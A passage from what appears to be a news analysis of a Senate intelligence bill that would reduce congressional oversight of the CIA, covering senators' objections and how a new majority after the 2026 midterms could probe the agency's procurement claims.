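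The Senate bill would reduce oversight in some respects. It would end Senate confirmation of the CIA's general counsel and repeal reports to Congress that the committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative. Senator Ron Wyden called the bill a "dramatic retreat" from congressional oversight. In their minority views, he and Senator Martin Heinrich objected that the majority had refused to debate certain classified activities. They did not identify the activities, and nothing suggests that these involved purchasing.

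Congress often adds all or part of the intelligence bill to the annual defense bill at the end of the year, as CyberScoop noted in July. If the provisions don't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, members will have to introduce them again.

By then the balance of power in Congress will have changed. Intelligence Online's *La CIA de John Ratcliffe à l'épreuve du tsunami démocrate des midterms* (2026) predicts that Ratcliffe will have to answer to a Democratic majority for his record at the CIA, his influence in the White House, the war with Iran and the politicization of intelligence. Those subjects are likely to get more attention than software contracts. Still, the party that controls a chamber chooses its committee chairs, who decide which hearings to hold and have the most say over subpoenas. One committee seat can also matter. Wyden's amendment to protect whistleblowers,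 who might tell Congress that an agency's figures are wrong, failed 8 to 9 on party lines.

A new majority in Congress could test the six-month claim without passing a law. In February 2027, it could ask the CIA for the start date, signing date, authorization date and current status of every purchase begun between 9 February and 9 August 2026, including canceled ones.
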